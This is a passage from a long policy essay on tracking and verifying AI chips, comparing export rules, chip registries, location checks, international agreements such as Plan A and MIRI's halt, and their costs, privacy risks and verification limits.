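The middle figure may already be out of date, since it comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One project is also unlikely to control every missing chip, since some would belong to small companies that had simply failed to report them.

The two groups disagree about how much it matters if this share of chips remains unaccounted for. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would fall far behind the open projects, and the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks such a project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to do so within months if nobody stops them.

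Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Each argument makes sense within its own plan. Under Plan A, the open projects keep advancing, so a secret project has to catch up with rivals that are still improving. Under MIRI's agreement, the open projects stop at 10^24 FLOP, which 300,000 H100s could perform in a little over two hours. A hidden stock that could be tolerable for ten years under Plan A might therefore ruin the halt under MIRI's agreement.

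Plan A has a different weakness, because a secret project could read the research that everyone else had to publish. Plan A tries to limit this by restricting new algorithms and relying mainly on additional chips for progress, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that governments should restrict the sharing of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar. A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments could limit that harm.

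### Chips and controlled medicines

Several critics said Plan A would create a surveillance state. Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, comparing the plan's chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these medicines and pharmacies that sell them must register and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also guard against theft and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centers that house them would have similar duties, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips.

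The medicine rules annoy doctors and patients, who face extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14, and few other people notice the rules. Alexander expects the same of Plan A and thinks it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. These numbers are guesses. Alexander's own guess was 40th to 75th, and a chip expert's was 20th to 95th.

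Alexander concedes two further drawbacks. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Governments might also have to tax phones and laptops, or require them to use chips that cannot train AI, if production headed toward twice its present level. Plan A estimates that someone would need to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. Nobody could do that secretly today, but it would become easier if there were many more devices.

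The comparison with medicines works well for factories, warehouses and resale. It makes the chip rules look harsher than they are in one respect, because a pharmacy has to record each patient's name, whereas a chip register would list companies. But the comparison fails once a chip is in use. Tracking Xanax reveals only that a patient takes it, while a chip in a data center may process the patient's questions to a chatbot about why they need it.

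Alexander's other main argument is that people already accept similar controls. Alexander notes that nobody called the customer checks in the January 2026 rule dystopian. Those checks are a weak precedent because they bind only exporters who want a license to sell certain chips to China. Alexander's example of chatbot monitoring is more relevant. Months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI banned the killer's account and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. Many users probably do not realize that their conversations can lead to such discussions.

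### What inspectors could read

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* approves of Plan A's openness about training but objects to what governments could learn from inference, the running of a trained model to answer its users. Inspectors would tap a data center's optical cables to verify that it was not secretly training a model, and governments would have physical access to readable text. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI, so people would be planning businesses and political campaigns on machines that a government could read.

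Plan A does include some privacy protection. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that data centers serving customers would remain private, and under the plan's "zero data retention" provision, AI companies would not store users' conversations. According to the critic, however, the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, running fairly weak models. A weaker guarantee would cover up to 100 million, and as many as 100 billion could have no guarantee. Because 100 billion is 5,000 times today's stock, these limits apply to a much larger future economy, but 100,000 is only half a percent of the chips that exist now.

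One reader doubted that this would change much, since the US government could in theory already monitor conversations on commercial chatbots and large clouds. The critic replied that open-weight models currently provide an alternative, because a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers and customers can choose a provider that promises privacy. As with strong encryption, the option can protect even people who rarely use it, because the authorities cannot treat everyone who does as a suspect. Another reader pointed out that officials now have to ask a company for its records and give a reason, but might not have to ask anyone if they could tap the cable.

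That last point seems the strongest. Laws could forbid officials to read what passes through the taps, but the taps would still be there if the laws changed, just as the Dutch population registry was still there under German occupation in 1941.

Engineers may be able to reduce the danger that inspections pose to users' privacy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, lists the privacy of AI users first among its design goals. The system would collect evidence through network taps and examine it in rooms with no outside connection, so that inspectors could learn whether a data center had broken the rules without taking users' data away. The design is at an early stage, and nobody has yet tested it in a laboratory.

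Kokotajlo would extend this approach to ordinary life. People would keep their own data, and the government would send in an AI program to answer one permitted question, such as whether the owner was a terrorist, and then delete itself. He thinks this could replace much of today's surveillance. It would also let governments query data they do not currently collect. When Rodriguez called these ideas a minefield, Kokotajlo replied that the result would be "crazy, and it might be bad."

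### Who decides what is dangerous

Another objection in the critique is that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what AI companies were doing, but not how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning while it works. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. In general, nations in the scenario ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout."

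The critic argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid this kind of contest. Members of the World Trade Organization accepted a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger side would not always win. Plan A would have each government give its main rival the power to wreck part of its economy, with no rules about what must happen before the rival uses it. The critic suspects that such rules would be hard to agree on, since any procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China.

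Nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar, which gives both sides much the same evidence of whether missiles are in the air. The critic points out that nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts often disagree about whether one is. A country might also destroy a rival's data centers for reasons unrelated to that danger. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain from attacks that destroyed data centers in both countries.

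MIRI's agreement needs less of a decision procedure because it sets a fixed limit. Any run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, even a harmless one, but inspectors from rival countries could apply the limit without agreeing about much else. An executive council would decide when to change the limit or end the halt. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, so there would be no third vote to break a tie.

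### How far the reply goes

One of Plan A's authors answered the critique point by point. On decision-making, the author wrote that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought disputes should be left to negotiation, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, when governments know little about what AI companies are doing.

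That is a reasonable defense against one of the four conditions Scott found behind the worst state projects, the high modernist belief that planners can work out the right design in advance. The plan does not prescribe how every dispute should end, and it puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow it. But it relies on officials to set the pace of AI progress for a decade and hold economic growth to one doubling a year, which takes a good deal of confidence in planning. The reply also does not answer the critic's practical objection that a government might well refuse to put its data centers at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle their disagreements.

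The critic also doubted that China would want a deal, since it might not expect to fall far behind. The author conceded that this would undermine the group's argument about China, but noted that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

On surveillance, the author argued that every alternative except a complete shutdown of AI development would be worse. Without an agreement, a few companies or one government could end up with all the most powerful AI, and the public would know little about how they used it. Scher and colleagues defend MIRI's agreement similarly. They accept that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the greater danger is that one to ten people will control superintelligence.

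Both plans would meet Scott's first condition, the administrative ordering of society through state records, more fully than any of the export rules. His third condition is an authoritarian state willing to use its full force, and China's government, a necessary partner in both plans, is already authoritarian. The reply accepted that either country could start with Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, but said that the other plans had the same problem. This comparison may well be right, but it does not make the record any safer.

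Another reader argued that this might happen because the governments carrying out any plan to spread power widely could choose a version that keeps the power for themselves, and would usually prefer it. China has a strong interest in checking that the United States is not hiding chips, but little interest in whether American officials read Americans' conversations. The reader found elaborate measures in Plan A to keep either country from leaving the deal, but none to make either respect its citizens' privacy.

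Plan A has a better answer to Scott's fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist. Its public logs would let journalists, academics and rival companies examine how developers trained their models, and might reveal that a president had secretly ordered an AI to be loyal to him. Because the research would be public, more companies could catch up. Alexander reports a prediction that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. A government would find it harder to control ten companies than one, particularly if some were abroad.

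These measures would help the public monitor AI companies but would not prevent government surveillance of the public. The author did concede that Plan A would still work "OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. But the author also thought that open models would probably lead eventually to terrorists engineering pandemics, though other defenses might prevent the worst.

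## What traceable chips cost, and who pays

Either of the international plans would cost far more than any of the export rules, because owners would have to move chips into monitored buildings and governments would have to let in a rival's inspectors. Most of the expense would come from what governments did with the records, and very little from keeping them. The same is true of the smaller schemes.

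### The price of the record

Mailing in randomly chosen chips and running landmark servers would each cost at most about $12.5 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the value of the H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023, about $17 billion at roughly $31,000 each. The Commerce Department's highest estimate for the cost of the 2024 cloud rule, $171.7 million, is about 1 percent of that value.

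Manufacturers would pay little to write the tracking software, and Nvidia already gives its own away. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" but gave no figure. The industry is probably more worried about lost sales. On March 5, 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting a rule to base export licenses on how much computing power a buyer wanted. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's 2 percent, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so its drop came to tens of billions, while the record-keeping estimates above total about $200 million.

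Cloud companies and data centers would do much of the paperwork, which would burden small firms more than large ones, as it does in banking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries self-certify, so a Malaysian competitor would need another method, such as audits or a timing check.

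The rule that BIS was drafting in March, and withdrew within about a week, reportedly had lighter requirements for purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 1,000 of which have about the computing power of 2,500 H100s. Fudan University expected that even these small buyers would have to disclose their owners, explain where their money came from and show that they had been in business before October 2022. The last condition is meant to exclude shell companies, but it would also exclude a genuine start-up founded in 2024.

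Foreign governments would have faced the largest demands. For projects of more than 200,000 chips, the draft would have required security assurances from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI from the recipient. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted similar terms, removing Huawei equipment and promising about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years. These are conditions for access to chips, and records matter mainly because they help Washington enforce them.

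Users would pay through higher prices and, under some of the plans, with their privacy.

### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

Thieves, saboteurs and foreign armies would like to know where advanced chips are. They would learn little from a leaked register about the biggest data centers, which are easy to find, but much more about small sites whose owners prefer to keep their locations private.

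The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, made a related objection to the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act. American and allied governments use the same chips in sensitive systems that exporters sell abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location function might be able to locate those too. The group worried more that attackers could use the function to get into the chips and disable them. The Senate bill also required two departments to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, which the group saw as a step toward a "kill switch" that could turn chips off remotely. Flaws would also stay in old chips after newer designs had fixed them.

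Supporters answer these points in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. They argue that a timing check needs only a software update, cannot read the owner's work or turn off the chip, and locates the chip only to within about 50 miles. Companies would keep the data and notify the government if they found credible evidence of diversion. These companies already record each chip's temperature and power use, and power use can reveal when a customer is training a model. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) adds that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data.

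This is a good answer for the timing check, because a circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,900 square miles, too large an area to help a burglar. The critics' prediction of slower chips also looks weak for a check done in software. A chip that stopped work for 5 ms every hour to sign a reply would lose one part in 720,000 of its time.

The answer is less convincing for a register that contains addresses, and Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep one. Leaving the data with companies wouldn't remove the risk, since a spy could attack Nvidia instead of BIS. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register of AI models rather than chips, but its advice to collect only what the register's purpose requires, and to keep it confidential, applies here too. To detect smuggling, BIS might need to record only each chip's owner and country in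 its central list, and could ask for an address when it sends an inspector.

Both sides cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Clipper exposed the content of messages, which a location check does not. The flaw let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, so it is a better precedent for smugglers defeating a location check than for the risk critics usually cite it for, that hackers could exploit one.

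The concern about a kill switch is harder to dismiss. Supporters say the act forbids one, but the clause they quote only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that would "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. A manufacturer could still add such a mechanism, and a later law could require it. According to CSIS, the draft was stricter and prohibited features that disable a chip without due process, but it left the possibility of slowing chips for a later study.

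Some supporters of tracking openly want to go further. Newsroom America reports that Foster, the act's cosponsor, plans a bill next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate, verified before they could connect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, recommends chips that must prove their location to function. Either kind of chip would stop working if its permission lapsed or the system that granted permission failed, and an attacker who took over that system could shut down many chips at once. The critics therefore have a stronger case against what might follow the act than against the act itself, which a company could satisfy through audits without adding anything to its chips.

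### China questions Nvidia

The Chinese government raised the same fear while the bill was still in committee. On July 31, 2025, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20 chip and to submit supporting documents, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, refers to "serious security issues" but doesn't describe any particular flaw.

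Nvidia immediately denied the charge, then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a secret way into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," whichever government asked for it. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But it defended software for monitoring chips, arguing that customers choose to use it and control it themselves.

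That distinction helped Nvidia in 2025, but the company made it harder to maintain by announcing that newer cloud companies abroad would have to run Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. No one has shown that the software contains a back door.

The regulator may have had other motives. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only two weeks earlier, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. An analyst quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Says No Backdoors In Chips As China Questions Security* said China was promoting Huawei's 910C chip as an alternative. A government that wanted its companies to buy from Huawei had reason to question the H20 even if it believed Nvidia, and the American bill gave it a plausible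 pretext.

Chinese criticism since then has dealt with disclosure and inspection rules as well as hardware. In an analysis of the draft rule that BIS withdrew, Fudan University objects to its "one-way transparency". A buyer of more than 1,000 chips would have had to tell Washington what its data center was for, who rented the computing power and perhaps even how its models were designed. American officials could also have inspected the servers and read the operating logs. Fudan warns that data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia would become American "enclaves". A Chinese university has an interest in telling America's customers this, but "one-way" is accurate, because the buyers would have received chips but no comparable information about American data centers. The two international plans avoid this objection, at least between the United States and China, by having each country inspect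 the other.

### Whether customers have left

American trade groups make much the same prediction as the Chinese critics. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that mandates could undermine global trust in American chips. TechNet, another industry group, adds that the act could conflict with other countries' rules on control of their data. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* concedes that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects to a mandate because it would give the impression that the US government controlled American AI products. But foreign buyers may see little difference between a government mandate and an Nvidia requirement that produces evidence for government audits.

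There is little evidence that buyers have switched, even in China. After Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s in January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy them later that month, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Chinese policy therefore seems to have shifted with the country's need for chips and its wish to support Huawei, and neither episode isolates the effect of tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both predict a loss of customers in other countries, but neither names one that has left. Nvidia's new requirement should provide a better test. If cloud companies in Malaysia begin to buy Huawei servers rather than install Fleet Intelligence, that will support the groups' prediction.

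The lobbyists also have an interest in the answer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up, and quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable." It calls the trade associations' position a catch-22, because they want tracking tested at a global scale before Congress requires it but oppose the deployment that would test it. However, a group of companies backed the act in a June 2026 letter and rejected the claim that it would hurt sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

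### Moving chips to where officials can count them

A million chips are easier to track in ten buildings than in ten thousand. Barnett advises governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent chips through the cloud instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centers. The aim is to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development later if they decide they need to. Barnett expects the cost today to be relatively small.

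This is the closest parallel in AI policy to James Scott's planted forest. Chips of one model are already alike, so Barnett's advice would instead reduce the variety of their owners, who include university laboratories, hospitals, small companies and governments that want machines in their own countries. Small buyers would be hurt first, like the peasants who lost their grazing long before the foresters lost any timber.

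How much a university would lose by renting chips instead of buying them depends on how much it uses them. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and electricity for the server might add $44,000 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting eight chips around the clock for the same period would cost about $700,000 at two dollars per chip-hour. A busy laboratory would pay more than twice as much to rent as to own, even with some money for repairs and staff included in the cost of owning. A laboratory that used the chips less than about 40 percent of the time would spend less by renting.

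Researchers can do some serious work on rented chips, such as Tee and Happel's work on fingerprints, but a cloud customer often can't reach a chip's built-in key. Researchers who want to open a server, change its firmware or run it on an isolated network generally need one of their own. People also learn to run a cluster largely by running one, and much of what they learn is practical know-how that a rental contract doesn't supply. If only a few companies employed people with this know-how, the governments keeping chip records might eventually struggle to find independent inspectors.

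A small AI company that had to rent chips might depend on Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which also sell AI services. A small country would face a similar problem with higher stakes. If its hospitals and ministries ran on rented chips abroad, a change in American policy could cut them off overnight. Chips it owned would keep working, unless they needed permission to function.

American policy already favors large suppliers in some ways. Because the November rule exempts American-owned companies from its country licenses, customers in the five countries may find it easier to rent from an American cloud than to buy chips. In March 2026, the Commerce Department also launched a program to export complete packages of American hardware, models and security measures through industry consortia that the government selects. Fudan University interprets this as a way to influence computing abroad through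 a manageable group of suppliers instead of reviewing every project. The program does not entirely exclude small firms, which can join consortia formed for particular deals.

The industry was concentrating anyway. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, and few organizations can afford them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and that share is due much more to their wealth than to registers. Barnett likewise says that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are already in relatively few large data centers. The chip industry grew into something close to a plantation on its own, whereas the Prussians had to clear a mixed forest before they could plant spruce.

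This reduces the effect of Barnett's advice but doesn't change who would bear it. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, which Barnett cites as a reason to act. A limit on sales to small buyers would not affect the five giants and would fall on the part of the industry that is still spreading out. The harm would depend on the threshold. A minimum purchase of eight chips would affect many laboratories, and a minimum of 1,000 would affect nearly all of them.

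### What officials do without a record

Officials who can't tell honest buyers from smugglers may restrict both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must either block exports to whole regions, which encourages buyers to look to China, or allow the exports and accept some smuggling. With checks, the Fund says, BIS could approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The November rule supports the claim about what happens without checks, since BIS now requires licenses for both countries.

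There is also some evidence that checks can replace a near-ban. The January 2026 rule opened the way for H200 sales to China in return for customer checks, a cap on sales and independent testing. But the safety of these sales depends on how well the checks work. According to Fudan University, Maxwell Roberts of IAPS objected that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and how their owners used them once they reached China.

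A government that gains a record of chips doesn't always give up its bans. The defense bill that congressional leaders have agreed on would combine the Chip Security Act with a measure that blocks sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports. That ban doesn't refute the case for checked sales to Malaysia, because in China the owner and the local government may both want to hide a chip's use. A better test will be whether BIS relaxes its licensing for Malaysia once it can see where the chips are. Tracking would make that safer, but BIS could still decide against it, and a Malaysian company could then pay for tracking and still have to wait for a license.

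### The six cases side by side

In most of the six cases, much of the cost falls on someone other than the government that wants the record. The last column includes both responses that have already happened and ones that critics or researchers expect.

| Case | Unit counted | Who keeps the record | Who pays | What changes in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries | Chips, by serial number | BIS in most US proposals; an international body in others | Owners and resellers for reports; taxpayers for checks | Some buyers stay below the exemption for small purchases; sellers may market chips for uses outside the rules |
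| Customer checks by cloud providers | Customer accounts and large training runs | Providers, with some reports to BIS | Providers, with small ones paying more in proportion; customers through prices | Some foreign customers move to clouds without checks |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | TPP available to companies from listed countries | Data center operators; BIS sees license applications | Operators abroad and their Chinese customers | Operators separate Chinese customers' machines; Huawei gains customers |
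| Timing a chip's replies | Greatest possible distance from a landmark server | Nvidia at present; BIS could run its own servers | Nvidia and data centers, or taxpayers | Owners keep chips connected; some buyers may distrust the chips |
| Inspections after the Super Micro case | Working servers in a building | Exporters keep shipment lists; BIS keeps inspection results | BIS, exporters and the companies under inspection | Smugglers allegedly used replicas; inspectors may start testing equipment |
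| International agreements | Nearly all AI chips, in H100-equivalents | A joint body or each country's auditors | Governments, chip owners and AI users | Chips move to monitored data centers; governments restrict research or make it public |

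## What a complete record of chips would not show

If one of these schemes worked perfectly, every registered chip would be where the record said, and officials would know who possessed it. They would still have to find out who was using it and who benefited from the results.

The owner of the chips, the company that trains a model on them and the company that runs the model can be three different parties. A bank in Frankfurt might own 1,000 H100s and rent them to a start-up in Lagos, which trains a model and publishes it. A company in Chile might then download the model and run it on eight chips of its own. The register shows the bank's chips, but the Chilean company benefits from the training for almost nothing. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable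 drive. Avellar and Grunewald sort their ten checks by whether they establish a chip's location, its user or its use, and none of the ten traces a finished model to the people who run it.

### Chips outside the record

Even a perfect register covers only the chips it was designed to cover. The best-known omissions are older stock and smuggled chips. Barnett adds that governments could create more omissions by stockpiling chips before an agreement took effect or by keeping chips in military data centers off the register.

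Registry proposals also tend to leave out gaming hardware, as Shavit's did. Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the internet, showed in *Agora* (2026) that such hardware can train a modest language model. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text), even though machines joined and left throughout. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run took 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have needed approval under MIRI's draft agreement. But at the same pace, reaching 10^24 FLOP would have taken more than four years, and reaching 10^26 more than 400, so gaming hardware is a small gap for now.

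Chinese-made chips are a bigger gap. BIS can make Nvidia report its sales, but it can't make Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, do the same. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would supply 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. A developer with a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could in principle complete 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days at 40 percent of peak speed. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

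The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. About half of the 1.5 million chips probably use slower memory, which makes them better suited to processing a user's prompt than to most other work. The figure in H100-equivalents doesn't account for memory, so it overstates what these chips can do. About 430,000 others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone.

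The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An American register could therefore locate every Nvidia chip in the world and still miss much of China's new computing power. Barnett considers new production far easier to track than chips already sold, but inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to count chips at a plant in China.

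### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared nuclear material to the agency and let inspectors visit the sites that held it. It was also running a secret weapons program, and inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors concentrated on particular facilities. Inspectors could therefore count all the declared material correctly without learning anything about what Iraq had not declared.

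The agency has since moved toward what it calls a state-level approach, which considers the country as a whole and adapts inspections to what analysts learn about its nuclear capabilities. A protocol the agency approved in 1997 also gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, including to some places with no declared material, and lets them take environmental samples.

For chips, a state-level approach would mean comparing a country's register with its chip imports, factory output, electricity supply and data center construction. If a country had registered 100,000 chips but built data centers with enough power for 500,000, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there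 are no undeclared uses. A register is a good starting point for the first task, but inspectors need evidence from outside the register for the second.

Intelligence agencies can supply some of that evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that governments can learn in broad terms what a rival is doing without its cooperation, such as how much it is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what it is computing. The heat from a data center shows only that machines are running. This is a disadvantage compared with nuclear inspection, where a speck of uranium on a cloth can show that somebody enriched it.

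### What the listed chips are doing

Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with audits of rented compute to find out what known chips are doing. A cloud provider would calculate the total computation each large customer used by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the share of that speed used, the time in use and the number of chips. It would report this total twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records. Usage records make the figure more precise, since a bill alone gives only an upper limit. Providers would also need to share information about customers who use several clouds, as American banks do to detect fraud.

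These audits could begin within about a year. Ansari rates the underlying billing data as usable now because providers already collect them, but the data do not cover companies that own their chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, in which case the total would look ordinary.

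A total also doesn't show what the computing was for. Researchers have trained software to distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which such classifiers were 95 percent accurate across ten model designs. Suppose an official used one on 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were undeclared training runs, and it misclassified 5 percent of both the training runs and the other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Those results would help the official choose which customers to question. But the test was run under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured the accuracy when a customer is trying to hide the work.

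Metering hardware would produce stronger evidence. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor," which could count the chip's operations and sign statements about the count. Processors on many chips could combine their counts to certify, for example, that a training run took less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything.

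The owner could even prove that no run above a certain size had ever taken place on a given set of chips. The proof would not cover chips without the device, and no chips have it today. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

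Harack and colleagues similarly judged in 2025 that an agreement regulating what data centers compute would be impossible to verify if governments adopted it immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### Six layers, three of them available

Because each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six "layers," each of which could verify an agreement by itself if fully developed.

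| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | Simple versions in use; the rest needs research | Rivals may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs design and testing | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Needs design and testing | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
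| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Part of the case for using several layers is that their chances of detection combine. If each of the six had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. Baker and colleagues think determined governments could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Without those three, the chance would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent.

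Even that may be too high, because all three depend largely on people who know about the violation. If a government picked a small, loyal staff for a secret project, the whistleblower program, the interviews and much of the intelligence work could fail together, and the chance of detection would fall back toward 30 percent. The technical layers are worth the expense mainly because they would fail for different reasons.

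### Training spread over many sites

The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Officials usually assume that such a project will be at one site, or a few very large ones, because chips used for training must constantly exchange data. Researchers have been finding ways to make them exchange much less.

The largest completed training run over the ordinary internet appears to be the one described in *Covenant-72B* (2026). About 20 participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part without approval. By the same rule of thumb, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, but only half the limit in MIRI's draft and 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. *ImportAI 449* (2026),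 an issue of a newsletter on AI research, compares the result to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

A larger model is already in training. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it has 100 billion parameters and trains at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. Cruz describes it as an early run, so it may not have used more compute than Covenant-72B, even though it has more parameters.

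None of this is close to the frontier, but it shows a problem that better record-keeping cannot solve. Even if all 20 Covenant participants had registered their chips at the right addresses, the register would have shown 20 small owners with nothing to connect them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that developers could exceed existing training thresholds by splitting a run among sites too small to require registration.

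Rahman's recommendations include whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, which could trace who paid for all the sites. Governments could also require smaller sites to register, but Barnett points out that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The number of people involved may help inspectors, because a secret project organized like those that Covenant and Pluralis ran openly would need staff or partners in many places, and any of them might reveal it.

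### What a training threshold measures

Even if inspectors added up every site correctly and knew exactly how much compute went into a model, they would not know how capable it was. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than the earlier GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it nevertheless used less training compute, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

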